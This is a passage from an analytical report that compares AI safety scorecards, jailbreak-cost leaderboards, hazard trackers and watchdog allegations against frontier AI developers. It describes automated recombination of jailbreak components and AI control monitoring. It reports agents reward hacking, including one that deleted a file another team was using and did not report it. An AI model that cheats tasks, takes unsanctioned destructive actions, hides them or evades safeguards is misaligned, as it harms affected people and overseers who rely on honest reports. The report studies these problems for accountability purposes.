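- Risk governance: who decides, who can challenge the decision and who audits it.

For each criterion a company can get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A zero means the framework doesn't mention the matter at all, and 50% means it covers the matter decently but with important gaps. Firm promises score higher than vague ones, so "we will" beats "we may consider". The researchers weight each criterion by how important they think it is, add up the results within each part, and then count each part as a quarter of the total. For Anthropic this gives:

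(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25

SaferAI rounds this to 34%, the highest score of the 12. The table shows some of the others.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 22% | 7% |
| Analysis | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 21% | 5% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 5% | 12% |
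| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 11% | 16% | 7% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 16% | 8% |

Anthropic leads because of its governance score. Without governance, it would average 29% and OpenAI 33%. No weight for governance is obviously correct, and reasonable people could choose different ones, so the order of the top two depends on the weight chosen. The large gap between these two companies and the rest does not depend on that choice.

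These scores are also out of date. SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and both Anthropic and Meta have since replaced their frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues accept that the low scores may partly reflect a young industry being held to standards that airlines and nuclear plants developed over decades. To see what is already possible, they combined the best scores that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of its competitors' best practices would get 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. In governance it would get 75%, against a median of 20%. The industry's youth is a weaker excuse for low scores in governance than in other areas, because a company doesn't need new science to appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

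The complaint is more convincing when applied to how much risk is acceptable. SaferAI wants companies to state a limit for each kind of danger, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Every company scored below 25% on this. Nobody yet knows how to estimate such numbers reliably for AI, so a precise limit might give a false impression of control. But SaferAI also gives credit for a limit in words, such as a scenario the company won't accept, and most companies haven't written a clear one.

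A company's score under this method depends heavily on how its framework is worded. Meta scored a point higher than Google DeepMind, although the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch, a one-person scorecard, both rated Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework described threat scenarios and monitoring in more detail, while Google DeepMind's used phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two assessments also counted things outside the companies' frameworks, such as safety research.

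A company may do more or less than it promises. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which it had promised to share test results. The criteria also mostly check whether a company has a process, not whether the process is good. A company could set a danger threshold far too high and still get credit for having one. Careful companies also have a reason to write vaguely, since California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. SaferAI replies that this exposure is what accountability means. That seems right, but a slightly higher score may not persuade a company's lawyers to accept the legal risk.

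SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which then came third in SaferAI's ranking, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The researchers disclose SaferAI's role in footnotes. The result needn't be biased, since a framework written with SaferAI's advice would cover what SaferAI looks for, but it would have been better for someone else to score it. Readers can at least check the work, because SaferAI publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, along with a suggested improvement.

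### AI Lab Watch and the problem of upkeep

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024. It listed actions that AI companies could take to improve safety and scored the companies on them. The launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, describes the project as unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated with any organisation, which on paper made it about as independent as an assessor can be.

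In May 2025, Stein-Perlman announced a new scorecard in the project's newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*. According to a notice on the project's website, Stein-Perlman no longer maintains the site as of September 2025, but might return to it or hand it to someone else. Reletter, a newsletter directory, still listed *AI Lab Watch* as an active weekly about nine months after its last issue.

Old scores remain available after work on a scorecard stops. SaferAI's comparison cites AI Lab Watch's scores of 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta, which predate Meta's current framework. A reader who found them today could easily mistake them for current ones. A funder might have tried to influence Stein-Perlman, but might also have paid for a successor. A scorecard that depends on one person's free time should show a prominent date on every score.

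### FAR.AI's leaderboard and its minimal standard

FAR.AI tests what happens when someone tries to misuse a model. Developers build in safeguards such as refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past these safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak.

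The researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and built software that recombines them automatically. They then tested four models under the same conditions with several hundred thousand prompts on topics including chemical, biological and cyber attacks. They counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. This threshold is sensible because a single success may be luck, while a universal jailbreak can be reused.

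| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 across all domains; $24 for cyber alone |

The $14,000 is a lower bound that depends on how hard FAR.AI tried, so we can't use it to judge which of the top two models is stronger or whether either would withstand an attacker with $50,000. The low figures are more reliable because they come from attacks that worked. But even they probably overstate the difficulty for a skilled attacker, because FAR.AI assumed little effort or expertise and found that, for some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. The dollar amounts also apply only to an attacker who has FAR.AI's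 software, which took expertise to build.

The Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which FAR.AI published alongside the leaderboard, defines attacks that any frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI included only attacks that other developers already defend against in their own products, so a developer whose model fails can't claim that nobody knows how to stop such attacks.

A pass means much less. FAR.AI says it doesn't certify a model as secure, since the tests cover a set of popular techniques and attackers will invent others. The standard will also rise as defences improve, so a pass under version 1.0 may not mean much in a year. The Transparency Index has the same problem because its indicators change, so results from both should be quoted with the version.

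FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. This would put pressure on the developers with the weakest safeguards, which matters because an attacker refused by one model can try another. But all four models on the leaderboard run on their developers' servers, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it to stop refusing. A purchasing requirement could improve safeguards on commercial services while attackers could still turn to open-weight models.

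### Gray Swan's tracker

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security services, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a much broader set of product tests. It has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. Some of the benchmarks measure safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and others measure how AI agents behave while doing ordinary work.

For misuse, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In the chemical tests, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. After 50 attempts, that is about 51% for the OpenAI model and 95% for Google's. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban the account long before the fiftieth, but a patient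 person may still be able to break a model with a low success rate per attempt. FAR.AI's price takes repeated attempts into account, so it is more informative for this purpose.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions to find new attacks and has paid more than $1 million in prizes. In one held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 participants succeeded at least once. An automated test like FAR.AI's, which assumes a low-effort attacker, can miss attacks that the most persistent participants would find.

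The results that drew the most attention were about "reward hacking", where an agent gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the job. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (*Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

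Cawley (2026) is headlined *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA cites some support for that inference from an August 2026 study, in which Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Gray Swan's scenarios don't test whether cheating on ordinary tasks predicts worse behavior.

Gray Swan has conflicting commercial incentives, because alarming results help to sell security products but the developers it ranks are also potential customers. Its changelog for December 2 lists a result for an Nvidia model under the label "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently a version with Gray Swan's own protection. If so, the company is grading its own product alongside other companies' products. A credit to Meta was added to the reward hacking benchmark the same day, which suggests that a developer helped make the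 test.

None of this shows that the numbers are wrong. Gray Swan has an independence policy, publishes its data for reuse and invites people to report errors. But it keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the tests, and they have to take the results on trust more than they would with a checklist. The results are more credible because FAR.AI, a nonprofit with no security product on the leaderboard, used different tests on earlier models and also found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models well ahead of Google's and xAI's.

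### The same companies under different methods

Four companies appear in all three of the main assessments.

| Company | Transparency Index (2025) | SaferAI (2025) | FAR.AI (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 34% | More than $14,000 |
| Google | 41 | 20% | Under $300 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 33% | More than $14,000 |
| xAI | 14 | 16% | $58 |

Google discloses more than OpenAI, but its model was far easier to break, so someone who used the Transparency Index to choose the more secure product would have chosen wrongly. The index is suited to other questions, such as whether a company discloses what data it trained on.

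SaferAI's ranking matches FAR.AI's more closely. The most suggestive case is xAI, which had the second-best score of all 12 companies for describing how its models might cause harm, but scored only 5% for its plans to prevent that harm. Its model, Grok, was the cheapest to break. Four companies are far too few to show that better policies lead to better safeguards. Still, a regulator with little money for testing could reasonably start with the companies that say least about safeguards in their frameworks.

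Product tests cover less than a company-wide ranking suggests. Gray Swan measured reward hacking at 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both from November 2026, and at 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results vary too much for one figure to describe Google, and a customer needs the result for the exact model it plans to use. A developer can also change a product's safeguards the day after a test. Neither FAR.AI nor Gray Swan can attack a model that a company so far uses only internally, where it may run with fewer safeguards than the public version.

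## Guidelight AI Standards and the report on xAI for SpaceX investors

Steven Adler and Page Hedley launched Guidelight AI Standards on 19 May 2026 to write safety standards for AI companies. Its first two standards cover transparency and the control of AI agents that companies use internally, which product tests can't assess. The same day, former OpenAI employees and several AI safety nonprofits tried to pressure xAI through prospective investors in its parent company, SpaceX.

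### Standards that an outsider can check

Both founders used to work at OpenAI. Adler led work there on product safety and testing for dangerous capabilities. Hedley advised the company on policy and ethics, and later organised a campaign against its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. Their experience should give them a good idea of what a developer could show an assessor. But any standard they write will apply to their former employer and its rivals, so readers need to know who funds the group and whether anyone there still holds shares in an AI company.

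If a transparency standard only told companies to "be open about safety testing", nearly all of them could claim to comply. A stricter, hypothetical standard would require a company to publish a dated list of the dangerous-capability tests it has run on a new model, naming whoever ran each one, before staff outside the testing team start using the model.

An assessor could check most of this from public evidence. An archived copy of the page would show when the list appeared, and any outside testers named on it could confirm their part. A blog post calling the testing "extensive" wouldn't count. But the public can't see when staff began to use the model, so the assessor would need access logs or the internal announcement to check that. A signed statement from a named executive would be weaker evidence, though the company would have something to lose if it were false.

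A requirement like this would also protect companies that are candid, as OpenAI was with the Future of Life Institute about the timing of its outside testing. If every company had to publish the dates, none would look worse just for answering questions about them.

In AI safety, control means limiting the damage an agent can do even if it has aims its developer never intended. Companies restrict their agents' access, record and review their actions, and keep the ability to stop them. A standard has to turn these practices into requirements an assessor can measure. A company that "monitors its agents" might review every action within a minute, or one in a thousand after a month, so a useful requirement would specify what share of actions must be reviewed and how soon. The standard could also require companies to provide the results of drills that test whether the monitoring works.

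Nearly all the evidence that a company meets a control standard is inside the company, and some of it should stay confidential, because a detailed account of the monitoring would help someone evade it. A company could therefore fully meet the standard and still be unable to prove it to the public without letting an auditor in.

Guidelight can't force anyone to do that. A voluntary standard needs someone who can make it costly to ignore, and shareholders are one candidate.

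### The letter to investors

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in an all-stock deal that reportedly valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion. Since then, investing in SpaceX's rocket and satellite business has also meant investing in xAI, an AI developer that the Future of Life Institute gave an F in July.

The former OpenAI staff and nonprofits argued that the market might not be fully accounting for xAI's downsides, according to Benzinga's *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks*. They urged investors to press SpaceX for more information before it published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. They asked whether SpaceX would keep competing at the frontier of AI and, if so, whether it would adopt "the safety and security practices upon which its peers are converging". SpaceX didn't respond to Benzinga's request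 for comment.

These are reasonable questions for a shareholder, but the one about peers assumes a lot about how good the peers' practices are. SaferAI had given their safety frameworks low scores, and four of the leading developers had weakened their pledges to pause. The peers had arguably converged on publishing frameworks and system cards. An investor who asked xAI to match them would be asking for more disclosure and better safeguards, but not for a firm pledge to pause.

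Some signatories had also worked for a competitor that was in a legal dispute with Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. This doesn't make their questions any worse, since SpaceX could have answered them no matter who asked.

### How poor safety could cost shareholders money

The argument to investors depends on poor safety costing SpaceX money, through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

SpaceX faces lawsuits and has set aside roughly $530 million for probable legal losses, tied partly to complaints about Grok's sexualised images, according to Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok's Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk*. But SpaceX went public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, so the reserve came to about 0.03% of the company's value, or four cents on a $135 share. Losses ten times as large would hardly have affected the price. However, the reserve covers only losses that SpaceX considers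 probable, so it excludes the unlikely but enormous harms that most worry AI safety groups.

MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX named the EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws on frontier AI as risks to xAI. Fines alone are unlikely to worry shareholders much, since California's maximum is $1 million per violation and SpaceX raised $75 billion in its share offering. An order to withdraw a product or stop training a model would hurt far more, but the possibility would worry investors only if they believed a regulator would issue one.

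The argument about customers is weaker than it first looked. Particle.news reports that few businesses had adopted xAI's products, and Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes are unlikely to appeal to customers such as banks. But xAI was also competing with popular tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, which businesses may simply have preferred.

SpaceX then also made money from AI by renting out computing capacity. Morningstar's *SpaceX earnings* attributes a sevenfold rise in the company's AI revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to these rentals. Businesses that rent the capacity don't need to care how easily someone can jailbreak Grok. The results also bear on the coalition's question about whether SpaceX would stay at the frontier, since they suggest it could earn a lot from AI without having the best model.

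### Whether anyone took it up

SpaceX warned investors about Grok in some detail, saying that its looser modes created heightened legal, regulatory and reputational risk. Swift (2026) called the disclosures "unvarnished" in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*. The coalition can't take credit for them, because although the filing became public on 20 May (Analysys Mason, *SpaceX IPO*, 2026), one day after the letter, SpaceX had given regulators a confidential draft on 1 April. Any effect the letter had on the wording would be in the amendments that SpaceX filed afterwards.

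A company can warn investors frankly about a risk without changing its behavior. US securities law lets investors sue over serious misstatements and omissions in these filings, so a company protects itself by describing every risk it can think of. For example, SpaceX could warn that "Unhinged" mode might get it sued and still keep selling it.

The banks that sell the shares can also face such suits, which gives them some reason to insist on full disclosure, but they also have a strong reason to play down bad news. Patton (2026), in *SpaceX at $1.75 Trillion*, notes that the 21 banks handling the offering stood to earn hundreds of millions of dollars in fees, and argues that investors should list the risks themselves.

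SOC Investment Group did complain to the Securities and Exchange Commission about missing information on xAI. In a letter described in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), it said that SpaceX had failed to mention the exodus of xAI's co-founders. The departures were already public knowledge, and in February Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) had suggested that they could spook investors. SOC wrote on 16 June, four days after the shares began trading, which was too late to help anyone who had bought in the offering.

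Another warning came on 11 June, just before the listing, when Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported a lawsuit by a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank. A court would have to decide whether the allegation is true, but it is the kind of information about a company's internal conduct that the coalition wanted investors to consider. The next day investors bid SpaceX's value up from $1.77 trillion to $2.1 trillion, according to Big Technology's *SpaceX's Valuation Is Crazy. Maybe That's A Feature?*. That gain was more than 600 times the legal reserve.

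### What large shareholders asked for

Some large investors also wrote to SpaceX, but about shareholders' rights. On 13 May, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026) sent *Letter to SpaceX re* on behalf of public pension funds in New York and California with more than $1 trillion in assets. Their six demands, none of which concerned AI safety, included equal votes for all shares, a board with a majority of independent directors, and an end to the rule that let Musk block his own removal.

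SpaceX's filing of 3 June still failed to meet at least five of the six. In a letter on 9 June, Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), an association whose member funds hold about $5.2 trillion set out what remained:

- Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the offering. His class of shares carries ten votes each, against one for the shares sold to the public, with no date on which the difference ends.
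- Only holders of that class can remove Musk as chief executive or chair, and Musk owns most of it.
- Shareholders can't bring class actions. They must take their claims to a Texas business court or, failing that, to arbitration.
- A shareholder needs 3% of the stock to bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues a company's directors on the company's behalf.

At the offering valuation, 3% of SpaceX was worth about $53 billion. To own that much, a new investor would have had to buy roughly 70% of the stock sold in the offering. The pension funds that wrote in May would have had to put about 5% of their total assets into one company.

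Shareholder proposals are a common way to raise social issues at a company's annual meeting, but SpaceX made proposals nearly as hard to submit. A shareholder must hold 3% of the voting shares for six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. If Musk has 85% of the votes, no other shareholder can meet the 67% requirement without soliciting him.

SpaceX's refusal of the pension funds' requests is better evidence about shareholders' leverage than the lack of response to the coalition's letter. The funds had far more money behind them than the coalition did, and they asked for things that many listed companies already provide. After turning them down, SpaceX still carried out the largest share offering in history.

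### The right to sue over the prospectus

The coalition mainly wanted disclosure, the area where US law gives shareholders their strongest remedy. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. The Supreme Court has called this remedy "virtually absolute".

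But a buyer must show that their own shares were among those registered in that filing. This is easy at first, when no other shares are trading. Once insiders start to sell older, unregistered shares, the two kinds mix, and a later buyer can't tell which kind they bought. Most companies delay this by barring insiders from selling for 180 days.

SpaceX let many of them sell sooner. Holders under the 180-day restriction could sell up to 20% of their shares after the second-quarter results, another 28% after the third-quarter results, and 7% on each of five set dates, for a total of 83%, or 93% if the price rose enough to trigger a bonus release. Musk can't sell for 366 days. The Council of Institutional Investors expected the mixing to start within two to three months, so someone who bought later and discovered that SpaceX had hidden a serious problem at xAI would probably have no claim under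 Section 11.

Because SpaceX also bans class actions, small investors who do have a claim must bring it alone, which is rarely worth the cost.

### Harms to outsiders and the rewards of speed

SpaceX is an extreme case. The pension funds called its rules even more restrictive than those at Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, where founders also hold shares with extra votes. But even if SpaceX gave every share one vote, investors might not use their votes to make xAI safer.

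If someone used an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients and the hospital would bear most of the harm. The developer would pay only if a court held it responsible, and its shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares. They would lose as much from a disaster that bankrupted the company as from one that cost society ten times what the company is worth. The people in Grok's sexualised images were outsiders too. The $530 million reserve suggests that courts can make the company pay for some of the harm to them, though courts are much less likely to manage this after a catastrophe.

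Large pension funds have a reason to think differently, because they own a slice of nearly every big company. A cyberattack that costs SpaceX nothing could still damage the banks and insurers in the same portfolio. The funds also can't easily sell. Levine and colleagues explain that much of the funds' money tracks stock indexes, so they will have to hold SpaceX once the main indexes include it. Their broad ownership is probably the best argument for working through investors, since it gives some of the world's largest shareholders a financial interest in preventing harms to outsiders. But a fund that can't sell its shares can't threaten to do so, and at SpaceX it can't outvote the founder either.

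Other investors may want the company to move faster. Morningstar (2026) calculated that $72 of the $135 share price was for the chance that SpaceX's AI business would succeed. To justify the full price, buyers would have had to put the chance of the most optimistic scenario at 77%, while Morningstar put it at 7%. People who have paid that much for rapid growth are unlikely to welcome a delay for safety testing. But the optimistic scenario depends on SpaceX putting data centres into orbit and supplying a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity by 2040, so a more careful release of the next Grok might not cost these investors much.

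### Using a prospectus without buying shares

Watchdogs can also use a share offering as evidence. A company can be sued over what its prospectus says, so it may admit things there that it leaves out of its marketing, and anyone can compare the two. In *This Week In AI Docs*, Ball (2026) made this kind of comparison for Anthropic, which expected to price its own shares on 18 November. Ball took six risks from Anthropic's prospectus, checked whether they also appear on the pages that Claude's users reach, and gave the company a C- (68.75%). The grade comes from one newsletter writer using a little-known protocol, but Ball links each claim to a primary source, so readers can check it.

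## The Midas Project: checking companies against their own promises

The Midas Project, which describes itself as a "watchdog nonprofit", makes the same kind of comparison that Ball made with Anthropic's prospectus, but it looks at companies' public safety promises. Tyler Johnston founded it in 2024 and was still its only employee in the summer of 2025, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*.

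The watchdog saves a copy of a company's dated promise, works out what would count as keeping it, and waits for the deadline to pass or the wording to change. If the company falls short, the watchdog publishes the promise alongside what happened. One person can do this from public documents. The method also avoids the dispute over whether SaferAI's criteria are too demanding, because the company wrote the standard itself.

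Johnston borrowed the approach from animal advocacy, as he discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*. For example, animal-welfare groups have long tracked whether food companies meet their own deadlines for switching to cage-free eggs.

When Johnston announced the group on an online forum, a commenter questioned the group's own transparency, complaining that its website didn't say who was behind it and that readers couldn't tell whether it was a competitor of the companies it targeted. Johnston replied that he had posted under his own name and that US law requires nonprofits to disclose details of their funding.

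### The Seoul promises

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records promises that sixteen companies made in May 2024. Each company said it would publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

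Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company published a framework on time. Deciding whether the framework contains a real threshold takes some judgment. No outsider can tell whether a company would abandon a model until the situation arises, and perhaps not even then.

The Midas Project published its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which rates each company, about a week after the Paris summit. The Midas Project (2025) concluded that most of the sixteen companies had not kept every part of the promise, and it named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. It also gave some credit, for example to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing biological weapons, cybersecurity and the danger of a model hiding its real aims.

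The headline finding combines different kinds of failure. Mistral had published no framework, and xAI had published only a draft. Meta had published a full framework shortly before the deadline, so its shortcomings were in the content. Readers need the individual ratings to see which companies ignored the promise.

At least ten of the original sixteen companies eventually published frameworks, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The tracker may have helped, but these companies had also made their promise to two governments, and several had published before the tracker existed.

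### xAI's missed deadline

In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, which put the deadline at 10 May. The Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed the deadline. xAI published the final version in August, about three months late.

This is about as clear a case as the method can produce, because the company set the date itself and promised a public document, so checking the promise required no interpretation. But a deadline check doesn't show whether the document is any good, and SaferAI gave xAI's framework a low score in 2025.

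Public embarrassment may have led xAI to publish sooner, but the Future of Life Institute was also pressing the company about the same draft, and xAI might have published in August anyway.

### The OpenAI Files

On 18 June 2025, The Midas Project and another advocacy group, The Tech Oversight Project, released "The OpenAI Files", a report of about 50 pages on OpenAI's history. They drew on hundreds of sources and organised their criticisms around broken promises, compromises on safety, conflicts of interest and concerns about the company's leadership.

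Readers can check some broken promises without trusting The Midas Project, such as OpenAI's change to its limit on investors' profits. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped early investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. It later planned to remove the cap. Both the original rule and the plan are on the public record. They don't settle whether the change was justified, since OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had expected.

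The material on leadership is harder to assess because it depends partly on what former colleagues say about Sam Altman. People who leave a company after a dispute may be well informed, but they may also be bitter.

The OpenAI Files also don't compare OpenAI with other companies. The Seoul tracker used the same questions for sixteen companies, so readers could see who did better. For the OpenAI Files, the two groups looked for one company's failures and found many. They didn't count the promises OpenAI had kept, or examine Anthropic or Google in the same way. The report is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI has broken or abandoned particular promises, but poor evidence that it does so more often than its rivals. The announcement called OpenAI an "unaccountable Big Tech giant", which makes clear that the two groups were campaigning.

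### OpenAI's subpoenas

Two months later, on the evening of 19 August, Johnston's roommate messaged to say that a man was at the door with legal papers. OpenAI was demanding documents from The Midas Project for its court fight with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit business.

OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to Particle News. It asked for information about their donors and for all their communications mentioning Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Johnston said that OpenAI also wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor the group had spoken to.

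Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was examining whether newly active critics had coordinated with Musk and who had paid for their campaigns. The Midas Project, Encode and the San Francisco Foundation all denied taking money from Musk. Six of the seven groups had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had filed a brief on Musk's side but denied any contact with him.

OpenAI had some reason to ask, because Musk ran a competitor, xAI, and had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. A secret campaign by him against the restructuring would have been relevant to the case. But The Midas Project was an unlikely suspect, since it had named xAI among the companies that broke the Seoul promise and had publicised xAI's missed deadline. Johnston said it had even called OpenAI "saintly" by comparison with xAI. OpenAI's demand for the group's contacts with Congress also went well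 beyond finding out whether Musk had paid it.

There is no publicly known ruling on whether The Midas Project had to comply with the subpoena it received. On 29 August, a federal magistrate judge temporarily blocked OpenAI from seeking more evidence about Musk's bid, including any involvement by Meta or Zuckerberg (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). That evidence overlaps with what OpenAI had asked the nonprofits for, but the ruling concerned the bid.

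Either way, the subpoena harmed the group. Johnston said that insurers refused to cover it because of the news coverage, and suggested that making an organisation uninsurable is one way to silence it. He had once put the group's funds at about $50,000, which would not pay for much litigation. The group can keep checking public documents under this kind of pressure, because the evidence is already available. A report like the OpenAI Files is more vulnerable, because former employees may stop talking to a group that could have to hand over its correspondence.

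### How SB 53 changed the stakes

Until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than bad press. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls SB 53 the first law in the United States to regulate the developers of frontier models. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They also must not mislead the public about whether they are following the framework.

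The law lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the company. As Johnston told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." The Midas Project had been checking companies against their own rules for two years, and under the law, breaking those rules could now be illegal.

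### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In effect, OpenAI was saying the model might help someone seriously damage computer systems.

Under the framework, a model at that level needs special safeguards against misalignment, meant to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

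OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card. On OpenAI's reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for extended periods). OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

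OpenAI has to be right about both what the clause means and what the model can do. Its reading of the clause makes technical sense, because a model that soon gets stuck without human help has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But if the clause applies to any model with High cyber capability, also requiring autonomy narrows the promise. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode, among other groups, so Calvin was hardly neutral, but anyone can check his reading against the documents.

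The timing also weakens OpenAI's case. OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report released with the model, although it could have amended the framework beforehand. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This seems right, because a commitment constrains a company very little if the company can decide what the commitment means on the day it must comply.

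The evidence about autonomy is mixed. OpenAI said the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on substitute tests, and that its internal experts agreed. It also admitted that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". A task can be long-running without needing the kind of autonomy OpenAI has in mind, particularly if a person is steering. But OpenAI hasn't stated a number of hours or days, so outsiders can't tell what it counts as long-range autonomy.

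The Midas Project went too far in one respect. It argued that OpenAI couldn't definitively prove that the model lacked autonomy, but no set of tests could prove that. If a company needs proof before it can leave out a safeguard, the safeguard will always apply. That might be a sensible rule for dangerous models, but the framework would have to include it.

The California Attorney General's office, which enforces SB 53, told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding on the allegation is publicly known, and no court has tested it. Fortune changed its headline on the day of publication to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim.

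### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 The Midas Project made a second allegation that requires much less interpretation. OpenAI had published a new document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the requirements of SB 53. In it the company said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign a tier from one to three for each:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
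- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, the system cards for these models don't mention the tiers. That leaves twelve ratings missing, four for each release. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations. OpenAI may also have assigned tiers without publishing them. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks, so it isn't clear that keeping the tiers private would comply with the law.

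The missing tier matters little for cyber offence, because OpenAI had already said publicly in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest it has. The omission is more serious for loss of control, which The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. Only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, readers of the system cards therefore had no equivalent rating from the older framework to use instead. A published tier might not have prevented that attack, which involved experimental models, but the public would have known how seriously OpenAI took the risk in the models it was selling.

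### California's lawsuit

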